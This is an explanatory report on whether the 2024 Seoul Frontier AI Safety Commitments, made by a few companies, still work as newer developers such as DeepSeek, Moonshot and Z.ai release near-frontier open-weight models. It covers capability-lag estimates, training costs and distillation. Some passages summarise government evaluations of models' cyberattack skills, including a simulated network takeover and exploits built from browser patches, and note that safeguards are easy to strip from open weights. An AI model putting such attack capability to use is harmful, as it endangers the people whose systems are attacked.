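# New AI developers and safety norms built for a few companies

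## What have AI companies promised, and why were the promises designed for a few of them?

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments are voluntary promises about the severe risks of advanced AI. The governments of the United Kingdom and South Korea announced them on behalf of 16 companies and research institutes at a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024. Each signatory promised to publish a plan for measuring and limiting the dangers of its strongest models, and to hold back any model whose dangers it could not limit.

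The UK government's press release that day, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, described the 16 as the most significant AI technology companies in the world. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, was not among them. On 20 January 2025, eight months after the summit, DeepSeek (2025) released a model called R1, announced that it performed on par with OpenAI's reasoning model o1, and let anyone download it under a licence that permits commercial use. The technical paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), reports that R1 was level with o1 in mathematics and behind it on one coding test. The commitments did not apply to R1 because DeepSeek had made none at Seoul. It has been an open question in AI governance since then how far this undermines norms that governments address to a short list of companies, and whether such norms can be extended to many developers.

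### Some terms

In this report, a developer is a company or institute that trains its own general-purpose models. Far more firms only use or adapt models that developers have trained. Training runs arithmetic operations over a body of data to set a model's weights, the very large collection of numbers that determines its output. Training compute is the number of those operations, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). A frontier model is a general-purpose model about as capable as the best that exist at the time, so an unchanged model can lose that status as better ones appear.

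Many developers keep their models' weights on their own servers and sell access, so they can watch for misuse, close an account or withdraw the model. The developer of an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, run and modify, gives up most of that control. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, nobody can recall such a model, users can run it where nobody monitors them, and they can more easily remove its safeguards, the measures that stop a model from helping with harmful requests. The report also says that open weights have large benefits for research, especially for people with few resources.

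A safety framework is a developer's published plan for measuring severe risks, setting limits and acting when a model reaches one. Several companies began to publish such plans in September 2023, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* by METR, a research non-profit that studies the dangerous capabilities of AI models. The plans are typically built from if-then commitments. For example, if tests show that a model could meaningfully help a novice make and use a biological weapon, the developer will tighten its security and restrict access.

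### From the White House to Seoul

From the start, governments sought commitments from specific companies. In May 2023 the White House called in the heads of Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, and on 21 July it announced pledges from those four and Amazon, Inflection and Meta. *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), copied in AGORA, an archive of AI governance documents, lists eight promises. The companies would test systems before release, partly with independent experts, share information about risks, protect unreleased model weights, and help outsiders report vulnerabilities. They would also develop ways to mark AI-generated content, publish what their systems can and cannot do, study harms to society, and build AI that helps with large social problems. The pledges contained no risk limits and no promise to stop. The White House had consulted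 20 other governments about them, but all seven companies were American.

The first international summit on AI safety, at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, was deliberately small. Matt Clifford, who helped plan it, said the venue and the wish for a focused meeting limited it to about 100 people, according to UKTN's *AI Safety Summit will be limited to ‘about 100 attendees’* (2023). The guest list in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) has 40 entries for industry, including Alibaba and Tencent but not DeepSeek. The governments present agreed in *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* that those who build unusually powerful and potentially harmful systems have a "particularly strong responsibility" for making them safe.

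A smaller group of ten countries, the European Union and nine companies backed a statement on testing, the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), under which governments would ensure that outsiders test frontier models before and after release. The group included neither China nor any Chinese company. The British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, justified the plan in the UK government's *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing* by saying that the public should not rely on companies to mark their own homework. Follow-through was poor at first. By late April 2024, three of the four big developers that had agreed to testing before release had not yet given the UK's AI Safety Institute access to their models for this, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

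More companies signed at the AI Seoul Summit, and they promised more. All seven companies from the White House pledges signed, along with two other American companies, IBM and xAI. The other seven signatories were Cohere of Canada, Mistral AI of France, Naver and Samsung Electronics of South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu, the only Chinese company among the 16. On the summit's second day, 27 countries and the European Union agreed to work out shared thresholds for severe risk. China joined the discussion, but the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* does not list it among the signatories. More companies signed the company commitments after the summit. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records additions up to February 2025, and METR counts four of them, for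 a total of 20 companies.

### What the Seoul text requires

*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (AGORA, 2024) gave signatories until the next summit, in France in early 2025, to publish a safety framework for severe risks. It groups their duties under three outcomes.

Outcome 1 covers risk management and contains most of the substance. A signatory has to assess the risks of its frontier models before deploying them and, "as appropriate", before and during training. The assessment should cover what the model can do, where people will use it, and how well the safeguards work. The signatory then sets thresholds, which are levels of risk it would consider intolerable unless reduced, explains how it chose them, and checks how close each model comes. It may define a threshold in terms of a model's capabilities, estimated risk, safeguards or setting of use, as long as someone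 can tell whether the model has crossed it. The framework must also say how the company will keep risks below the thresholds and what procedure it will follow if a model reaches one. The company continues only if it judges that the remaining risk is below the threshold.

In the best-known clause, signatories promise that "in the extreme" they will not develop or deploy a model at all if they cannot keep its risks below the thresholds. This is a strong promise on paper, because it covers development as well as deployment and makes no exception if a competitor goes ahead. In practice, the company chooses the thresholds, runs or commissions the tests, and decides whether its own countermeasures are enough. Governments and other "trusted actors" should have a say in the thresholds, but the text gives none of them a veto. Signatories may also change their approach later if they explain the change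 publicly.

Under Outcome 2, on accountability, a signatory has to assign people, responsibilities and enough resources to carry all of this out, and keep reviewing its internal arrangements. Under Outcome 3, on openness, signatories have to report publicly on how they implement the commitments, except where publication would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree out of proportion to the benefit to society. They should still share what they leave out with trusted actors, such as the government of the country where they have their headquarters. They also have to say what part, if any, outsiders play in assessing their models and frameworks.

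There is no inspector and no penalty, so the published frameworks are the main evidence of compliance. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* showed in late 2025 that 12 of the 20 signatories had one. Six had published nothing, IBM had summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had issued a framework for AI that runs on its devices. The frameworks have since become fuller, at least among the leading American developers. In July 2026 the *AI Safety Index Summer 2026*, an assessment of AI companies by the non-profit Future of Life Institute, noted progress at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI but concluded that the documents have "weak teeth". Some lack numerical thresholds, audits by independent bodies, or a clear statement of who decides. The promise to hold back a model depends on having both a threshold and a decision-maker.

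### Why a short list looked sufficient

In 2024 it was reasonable to think that 16 signatories covered most of the problem, mainly because frontier models were so expensive to train. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) estimated the cost of the largest training runs in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*. Because chips outlast a training run, the estimates included only the value the chips lost during the run, plus electricity. On that basis GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, cost $40 million to train. Buying the hardware cost about $800 million, which is a better indication of who could enter the field. The cost of the largest runs had grown 2.4 times a year since 2016. At that rate, the $40 million would grow about 28 times, to $1.1 billion, in the nearly four years to the start of 2027. Cottier and colleagues concluded that only the best-funded organisations would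 be able to pay for frontier models.

The cost of building leading AI systems has kept rising. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the cost of developing one from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a study of national AI capability, cites cost growth of 3.5 times a year since 2020 and projections of one to three billion dollars per model for late 2027. It also cites a capital cost of close to forty billion dollars for a one-gigawatt data centre.

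The 2.4-fold trend is based on 41 models, each among the ten with the most training compute when it was released, so a cheap model that performed just as well could not have entered the sample. The trend therefore measures what the biggest spenders spent, not how much a rival would need to match them some months later. A newcomer could also rent hardware instead of buying it. Estimates based on cloud rental prices were, on average, about twice as high as figures like the $40 million one, but far below the cost of buying the hardware.

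Developers who rented chips still depended on the few companies that had them. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) described a supply chain dominated by single companies at several stages. NVIDIA had over 90 per cent of the market for the design of data-centre AI chips. Manufacturing relied heavily on TSMC in Taiwan, which in turn relied on lithography machines that only ASML makes. A few large providers dominated cloud computing. The paper argued that compute was unusually well suited to regulation because governments can detect, count and withhold chips, unlike data or algorithms, though it added that the supply chain could change. At the time, an organisation that wanted to train a frontier model had to get its chips through a handful of firms, and it would have been hard to do so unnoticed.

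Geography also helped. Nearly nine in ten of the notable models of 2024 came from the United States or China, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which uses a list kept by the research organisation Epoch AI. A host government with a hundred seats could plausibly invite every company that mattered, and most of those companies had a home government attending.

### Olson's argument about small groups

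Having few developers also ought to make agreement easier. The economist Mancur Olson worked out in the 1960s why small groups often manage to provide something that all their members want while large groups fail to. Suppose that some safeguard benefits every firm in an industry, whoever pays for it. It might be a reliable test of whether a model can help someone to make a biological weapon, which spares all the firms the scandal and the emergency laws that would follow an attack. Let *B* be the benefit to the whole industry, *C* the cost to the firm that provides the safeguard, and *n* the number of firms, and let each firm receive an equal part of the benefit. A firm that pays for the safeguard by itself gets *B/n* and spends *C*. It gains only if

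*B/n* > *C*, or equivalently *n* < *B/C*.

If something that costs $10 million brings an industry $100 million in benefits, shared equally, each of 5 firms receives $20 million and would pay the whole bill rather than go without. With 25 firms, each receives $4 million and would lose $6 million by paying alone, so none does, and the industry forgoes a net gain of $90 million. A firm gains by paying alone only if there are fewer than 10 firms. Splitting the bill among all 25 would cost each only $400,000, but each would do better still if the other 24 split it.

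Even the group of five will spend too little on the test. Each firm counts only its own share of the benefit from improving it, so a firm will spend an extra dollar only if that dollar brings the industry more than five dollars (more than 25 in the larger group). Olson also described an intermediate case, in which no firm gains by paying alone but each can see what the others do. A firm may then keep contributing because it expects the others to stop if it does. Olson thought the outcome in this case was indeterminate. The Seoul commitments look like an attempt to work within this intermediate case, since each of the 16 parties has to publish a document that the others can read.

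The model fits AI badly in several ways. First, firms do not have equal stakes. If one of the 25 has 30 per cent of the industry's stake, its share of the benefit is $30 million, so it will pay the $10 million while the other 24 benefit without paying. Safeguards of this sort can therefore survive the arrival of many small developers, as long as some large ones keep a large stake.

A more serious difficulty is that most of the harm would fall on people outside the industry. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this a typical market failure, because a developer's expenses don't include all the harm its product does to society. Suppose that $90 million of the $100 million in harm that the safeguard prevents would have fallen on the public. The industry then gains only $10 million, or $2 million for each of five firms, and none of them pays for the safeguard even though the group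 is small. So the small number of firms would not by itself have produced the promises of 2023 and 2024. Governments presumably supplied part of the motive. When the White House announced the companies' pledges, for example, it also said that it was preparing an executive order and planned to seek legislation.

Olson's condition also assumes that one provider is enough, which is true of a published test because everyone can use it. But a promise to withhold a dangerous model protects the public only if every developer able to build such a model withholds it too. If each developer keeps its promise with a probability of 95 per cent, independently of the others, the chance that all of them do is 77 per cent for 5 developers and 28 per cent for 25. A developer that breaks its promise may also win the customers whom the others turn away. Olson observed that a single firm outside an agreement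 to keep prices up can take most of the gain, and he concluded that such agreements usually need every firm in the market. The Seoul promise not to deploy likewise depends on every developer, so it is more sensitive to their number than *B/n* suggests.

### The assumption behind the list

The Seoul approach thus rests on an assumption about the developers that matter, which has four parts.

1. They are few. High costs and scarce chips were the grounds for believing this, and small-group agreement depends on it.
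2. They can be identified. Somebody has to know whom to invite before the dangerous model exists. The Seoul text does define frontier AI by capability, but the definition only settles which of a signatory's models the promises cover. It brings in no company that has not signed.
3. They can be brought to agree. Each needs a reason to sign and to keep its word, whether that is its reputation, its customers or pressure from its home government.
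4. They keep control of their models. Thresholds and countermeasures work after release only if the developer can still change or withdraw what it released. The text mentions model weights only to ask for the protection of proprietary and unreleased ones, yet two signatories spoke up for open release in the very press release that announced the commitments: the head of the Technology Innovation Institute restated its commitment to open-source its language models, and Meta's Nick Clegg praised the company's own, Llama 3.

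The parts can fail separately. Five developers that all publish their weights would be easy to find and perhaps willing to sign, but they couldn't take a model back once it was released. Fifty developers that keep their weights private would still control their models, but a summit host would struggle to get them all to agree. DeepSeek was on neither the Bletchley guest list nor the Seoul list, and had promised nothing at either summit. When it released R1, a model near the frontier, it published the weights and so gave up control of the model the same day.

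## How far behind the leading developers are the newer ones?

By most estimates, the strongest models that newer developers released in 2026 were two to eight months behind the leaders. This capability lag is the time between the release of a leading model and the release of another developer's model with equal measured ability. The estimates depend a good deal on the tests used to compare models.

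*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses the simplest method. It compares models on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis that puts models from different years on one scale. For each open-weight model, it counts the days from when a publicly available proprietary model first scored as high to when the open model's weights became public. By this measure, DeepSeek's R1 was 130 days behind. The Chinese company Moonshot published the weights of its Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, 64 days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1, which had reached the same level.

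By 3 December Kimi's lag had grown to 93 days, only because another 29 days had passed. The lag is 52 days if measured to 23 October, when Moonshot began selling access to the model, according to *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026).

### CAISI's scale

The US government's estimates come from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), its body for evaluating AI models. Strong models soon get similar scores on any single test. When CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, the model solved 96 per cent of one set of competition mathematics problems, the same share as OpenAI's much stronger GPT-5.5. CAISI therefore combines many tests using item response theory, a method used to design school and psychological exams. The method estimates each student's ability and each question's difficulty from the pattern of right and wrong answers. CAISI treats models as the students and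 tasks as the questions.

The result is a score on which 400 points mean tenfold odds of solving a task, where the odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. If *a* is a model's ability and *d* a task's difficulty, the model's odds are

10^((*a* − *d*)/400).

When two models attempt the same task, *d* cancels out, and the ratio of their odds depends only on the difference between their scores. CAISI (2026) put GPT-5.5 at 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro at 800, a difference of 460 points, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task should be about 14 times as high (10^(460/400)). If DeepSeek's model has a 50 per cent chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 should have a 93 per cent chance, and if DeepSeek's model has a 10 per cent chance, GPT-5.5 should have about a 61 per cent chance. Each score has a margin of error of ±28 points, so if the two errors are independent, the true ratio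 is probably between 11 and 18.

CAISI estimates a model's lag by comparing its score with those of earlier American models. V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, so CAISI put the lag at about eight months. Even a short lag can mean a large difference in ability when the leaders are improving quickly. Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, scored 999. GPT-5.5 came out 11 weeks later and scored 261 points more, which corresponds to 4.5 times the odds of success.

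The method assumes that models differ in one general ability, so if one model has 14 times another's odds of solving one task, it has 14 times the odds on every other. The real results are less regular. GPT-5.5 beat V4 Pro by 79 per cent to 46 on a set of abstract puzzles but only by 81 to 74 on a well-known set of software repairs. CAISI gives equal weight to each of five fields (cyber, software, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics), and different weights would produce a different estimate of the lag. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, warn that AI benchmark data often depart from the conditions of human testing. One difference is that an exam board can fit its statistical model to thousands of students, whereas CAISI had 35 AI models.

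### From GLM-5.2 to Kimi K3.1 Pro

The next strong Chinese model was GLM-5.2, released on 16 June 2026 by Z.ai, which had signed the Seoul commitments under its earlier name, Zhipu. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found the model level overall with OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released six months earlier, and level with Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, in cyber skills such as finding and exploiting software flaws.

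The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reached a similar result. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 on 70 short tasks. In simulated attacks on whole networks, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which is nearly seven months older than GLM-5.2. AISI trusts the network result less because it has only a few such simulations. It had measured gaps of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025, so the lag in cyber skills has shortened. AISI also thinks its set-up slightly underrates open-weight models, because it made no special effort to bring out their best performance.

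Kimi K3, which Moonshot released on 16 July, was better than GLM-5.2 at cyberattacks but far from the best. The two governments' institutes tested it together in the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In one test, they gave models 41 known flaws in the engine that runs web code in Chrome and asked them to build attacks using those flaws. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent, while the top American models averaged 76 per cent, according to Shen (2026), in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, an attack that lets the intruder run any code on the target. The strongest models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. The institutes did not convert these results into months, but on Raschka's broader measure, Kimi K3 was 95 days behind when its weights came out.

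Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October, looked even closer. It scored 55 on the version of Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index then in use, behind only Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 (58) and ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (53). Four days later, Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced a new version, in which tests with private questions or answers make up 60 per cent of the score. Opus 5.5 stayed at 58 and GPT-6 Astra rose to 57, but the same Kimi model fell to 46.

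### The dispute over private tests

DeepSeek's own technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), had estimated that V4 Pro trails the frontier by about 3 to 6 months, compared with CAISI's estimate of eight. DeepSeek's estimate covers only standard reasoning benchmarks, on which V4 Pro beat GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, both from late 2025, and fell slightly short of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, from early 2026. The report also says that V4 Pro trails the leading proprietary model on tests of knowledge and is slightly worse than closed models at agentic work, in which a model carries out a task over many steps.

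CAISI's larger figure is harder for outsiders to check. In one of its tests, PortBench, a model must rewrite a program in another programming language. GPT-5.5 scored 78 per cent and V4 Pro scored 44 per cent. CAISI keeps the tasks private, so nobody else can rerun the test or see whether the tasks happen to suit American models. CAISI also has an interest in the result, since NIST, its parent agency, describes it as a key element in NIST's efforts to advance American leadership in AI.

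Evaluators keep tests private to avoid contamination. If a benchmark's tasks are on the internet, they may have been in a model's training data, and its score then partly reflects memorisation. CAISI had also committed to its tests in advance, so it could not pick those on which DeepSeek did badly, and it reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to rule out errors in running the model. Only two of its nine tests of V4 Pro were private. V4 Pro also did badly on a public test, a collection of 285 hacking puzzles, where the gap was just as wide, at 71 per cent to 32. Private tasks therefore cannot account for the whole difference between CAISI's figure and DeepSeek's.

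Other evaluators see a similar pattern. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, puts open-weight models 8 to 10 months behind on private tests and 4 to 6 months behind on public ones. Artificial Analysis gave private tests more weight in September 2026, saying it wanted to prevent gaming. This doesn't prove that anyone trained on the answers, because the private tests may contain more long, practical tasks, on which newer developers' models are weaker anyway. In October, Artificial Analysis both changed several of its tests and made more of them private, so Kimi's fall has more than one possible cause.

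*How far behind is open-source AI?* falls at the low end, using a method like Raschka's on an earlier version of the Intelligence Index. The table shows how much the choice of test matters for the same model.

| Model and release date | Lag at release | Basis of comparison |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | 8 months | CAISI, overall |
| | 5 months | AISI, short cyber tasks |
| | 3 to 6 months | *DeepSeek-V4*, reasoning only |
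| | 2.2 months | *How far behind is open-source AI?* |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 6 months | CAISI, overall |
| | 4 months | CAISI and AISI, cyber |
| | just under 7 months | AISI, attacks on simulated networks |
| | 3.4 months | *How far behind is open-source AI?* |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | 95 days | Raschka |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, October 2026 | 64 days | Raschka, from the release of the weights |

The cyber figures of four to seven months are probably the most useful for judging the gap in dangerous abilities. They measure one such ability directly, and two governments' institutes reached them with largely separate tests. They are also close to the long-run average. According to Epoch AI, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months, and every model at the frontier in that time was American.

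All these lags are measured from public releases, but leading developers also have stronger models that they have not released. OpenAI, for example, announced o3 on 20 December 2024 and released it on 16 April 2025, according to Epoch AI's data. If the announced version was as good as the released one, a rival that matched it in mid-June 2025 was two months behind by release date but actually six months behind. Newer developers have unreleased models too, so the public figures understate the lag only to the extent that the leaders hold theirs back for longer.

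### How many developers are close?

The same Epoch AI data allow a rough count of developers by country. In late May 2026, the best score that any released model had reached a year earlier was o3's 147.3, on an index that combines many benchmarks. At least eight developers had by then released a model that scored as high:

- in the United States: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI
- in China: Moonshot, Alibaba and Z.ai.

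DeepSeek's V3.2 fell just short, at 146.5. But CAISI found that the newer V4 Pro was level with a model from August 2025, so DeepSeek also belongs on the list, bringing it to nine. xAI qualified by less than 0.2 points, and the margins of error are around three points or more. All nine except Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot were on the Seoul list of May 2024.

Amazon, another Seoul signatory, has since joined the field. It published the weights of a model called Ergo on 1 December 2026, and Raschka puts the model 175 days behind. The Chinese phone maker Xiaomi probably qualifies too. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro was among the best open-weight models until Kimi K3.1 Pro overtook it. Including Xiaomi would make eleven developers, six American and five Chinese.

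Eleven is still a small number, and just two companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, held the first five places on Artificial Analysis's new index in October 2026. Thinking Machines Lab, an American newcomer, scored 26 at best that month on an index where the leaders scored 54 to 58, according to FutureSearch (2026). But when CAISI evaluated Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in late 2025, it noted that a growing number of Chinese companies were reaching the domestic frontier and the frontier of open-weight models.

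### How many have passed a fixed level?

The number of developers whose models can do a particular dangerous thing can keep rising for years while the number near the frontier stays the same. The frontier moves, so a developer has to keep improving to stay near it, but it only has to reach a fixed level of ability once. If the leader reaches that level in January, a developer with a steady lag of six months reaches it in July, and one with a lag of twelve months reaches it the following January. To stay below that level for good, a developer's lag would have to grow by about a month every month, which would mean it had stopped improving.

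In August 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 150 points on Epoch AI's scale, and no other developer had released a model at that level. By late May 2026, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta, Moonshot and Alibaba had all passed 150, and Z.ai was less than a tenth of a point short. OpenAI's best score had risen to 159 by then.

General scores don't measure danger, but the same thing has happened with a simulated cyberattack. UK AISI built a simulated company network of about 20 machines, called The Last Ones, which an intruder can take over in 32 steps. It estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. By the time UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 in July 2026, four publicly released closed models had completed the attack, the best of them in six or seven attempts out of ten. Kimi K3 completed it in one attempt out of ten and reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American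 models. The institutes concluded that the ability is no longer limited to a small set of models. By their account, Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself once someone gives it a way in. The simulation has no active defenders, so it provides little evidence about attacks on well-protected networks.

AISI describes the lag as preparation time, in which defenders can use the best closed models to fix weaknesses before attackers get similar abilities without the same safeguards. The level of ability that counts as dangerous may therefore rise as defences improve, but only if defenders use those months, and they may not have many. In October 2026 Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported that Z.ai's GLM 5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the updates. AISI declined to predict whether open-weight models would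 repeat the large jump in cyber skills that GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Mythos Preview made in April.

The two numbers matter differently for the Seoul commitments, which cover only frontier models. A model that can break into a small company's network stops counting as a frontier model once the leading developers' models are far enough ahead of it, even though it can still break into the network.

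## Why can newer developers catch up at lower cost?

DeepSeek built R1 on V3, a model it released in December 2024. Training V3 cost $5.576 million by DeepSeek's own account. DeepSeek used 2,048 H800s, graphics processors (GPUs) that NVIDIA made for the Chinese market. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) calculates the cost by multiplying the 2.788 million GPU hours of training by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. About 96 per cent of those hours went on pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text. V3 learned from 14.8 trillion tokens, which are words or parts of words, in less than two months.

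The $5.576 million covers only chip rental for the final training run. It excludes salaries and, as DeepSeek acknowledged, earlier research and test runs. A developer that bought its chips would have to pay for all 2,048 at the start. Still, V3 cost much less than GPT-4 when both are priced at rental rates. Cottier and colleagues' estimate of $40 million for GPT-4 would be roughly $80 million at rental prices, or 14 times V3's cost. DeepSeek reported that V3 was comparable to GPT-4o, a later and stronger model than GPT-4.

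DeepSeek later put the cost of R1 at $294,000, which covers only the extra training that turned V3's base model into a reasoning model. *DeepSeek-R1* breaks this down into 101,000 GPU hours for a preliminary version called R1-Zero, 5,000 for producing training examples and 41,000 for R1 itself, again at $2 an hour. The total excludes trials on a smaller model, which DeepSeek ran on different chips. The final runs for V3 and R1 together cost about $5.9 million.

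V3's training compute can be estimated from its size. Training takes about six operations per token for each parameter in use: two to compute the model's output and four to work out how to adjust the parameter. V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token, so the total is

6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

*LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) used a different method to calculate 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP and predicted 2.5 million GPU hours, close to what DeepSeek reported. The reported hours are therefore believable without assuming any hidden trick.

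### Better algorithms and published methods

Much of the saving comes from V3's mixture-of-experts design. The model has 671 billion parameters, most of them in small sub-networks called experts. For each token, a router scores the experts and uses only the few with the highest scores, so only 37 billion parameters are active at a time. Using all 671 billion would have taken 18 times as much arithmetic.

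The mixture-of-experts design was several years old when DeepSeek used it, but it is hard to use well. If the router keeps choosing the same experts, the chips that hold the others sit idle. Developers usually add a penalty for imbalance, but too large a penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek instead adjusted the router after every training step, slightly lowering the scores of overloaded experts and raising those of underused ones. It also did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which take half the memory of 16-bit ones, and had chips exchange data while computing.

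*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) compares V3 with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which performed about as well or worse despite taking 11 times as many GPU hours (30.84 million) on better chips. Meta's model uses all of its 405 billion parameters for every token, also 11 times as many as V3 uses. American developers can train cheaply too. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss took 2.1 million GPU hours, according to *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026).

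Other developers did not have to rediscover DeepSeek's methods, because DeepSeek published them. Subbarao Kambhampati, who reviewed the R1 paper for *Nature*, said in Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models* that DeepSeek had "basically showed its hand". The paper describes a form of trial and error in which the model attempts problems with known answers and training reinforces the attempts that succeed. Huan Sun, a researcher at Ohio State University, said in Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* that almost all work of this kind on language models in 2025 might have drawn on R1.

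The leading American companies have become more secretive about their methods. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) notes that OpenAI published details of GPT-2's architecture, data and algorithms in 2019 but almost none for GPT-4 in 2023. Unpublished methods spread mainly when employees change jobs, something leaks, or another team has the same idea. These routes are slower than reading a paper, so newcomers' access to good methods depends partly on whether developers like DeepSeek keep publishing.

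### Open weights as a starting point

A company can skip most of the work by starting from a model whose weights someone else has published. Training R1 from V3 took 147,000 GPU hours, compared with 2.788 million for V3 itself, so anyone who downloads V3 starts with 95 per cent of the combined computing already done. DeepSeek also built on other companies' models when it trained six smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama families on 800,000 examples prepared for R1. *Buy versus Build an LLM* lists a version of Llama for Southeast Asian languages that took about 76,000 GPU hours to adapt, less than 3 per cent of V3's total.

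Prominent American developers have also built products on Chinese open models, Hsiao (2026) reports in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*. But a firm that can only adapt a model has to wait for someone else to publish the next one. So open weights increase the number of organisations that have a capable model more than the number that can train one from scratch.

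### Distillation

In distillation, a developer sends questions to a stronger model, keeps the good answers, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. In a 2024 project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and had another OpenAI model translate them. They then trained a Qwen model further on the resulting 10,750 examples in two languages. Reuters found the project in a review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, described in *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026). A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the method appeals to firms short of computing power because they can reuse the answer to one expensive query many times.

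Developers also distil their own models. DeepSeek improved V3's reasoning by training it on outputs from a model in the R1 series that it had not yet released. Distillation is legal in itself, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' outputs to train competing models.

On 8 September 2026 the US National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. They named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies alleged that the companies had extracted billions of tokens since at least late 2024 and that distillation was "the core" of their strategy, CyberScoop reported. The agencies also said the Chinese government probably knew about this, but they gave no direct evidence that it had directed the companies. A spokesman for the Chinese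 embassy dismissed the accusations as a deliberate attack on China's development in AI, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*.

The agencies also called the $5.6 million figure for V3 misleading because it omits the cost of distilled data. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) points out that they offered no independent accounting. The data may have cost little. If a million tokens cost $15, a billion would cost $15,000, or about 0.3 per cent of the reported cost of V3. The main saving would come from not having to repeat the research behind the American models, whose cost is much harder to estimate.

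The dates also weaken this part of the accusation. The agencies linked DeepSeek's campaign to V3 and R1, but one of the models it allegedly targeted, GPT-5, came out in August 2025, months after both, so its outputs could have helped only with later versions. Several GPT-4 models on the agencies' list, however, are old enough to have been used for the original V3 and R1. DeepSeek told *Nature*'s reviewers that R1 did not learn by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, though V3's training data came from the web and so would have included some AI-generated text. Lewis Tunstall, another reviewer, said that he could not be completely sure, but that other laboratories' attempts to reproduce the results suggested that DeepSeek's method worked well enough without examples from OpenAI's models.

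Accounts differ on how much of the catching up distillation explains. At talks in Chengdu in July 2026, American officials raised the practice with Chinese regulators, who defended it as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, and said it was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Training the same model with and without outputs from American models would be a good test, but only the accused companies could do this for their own models.

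Standard formulas predict V3's low training compute from the model's size and the amount of training text, so distillation isn't needed to explain it. The agencies' case is more plausible for 2026 models. They allege, for example, that Moonshot used outputs from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, and that Z.ai extracted reasoning from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Developers mostly train models to reason and carry out long tasks after pre-training, when a modest number of good examples can help a lot. A developer using distillation still needs a strong base model and plenty of chips.

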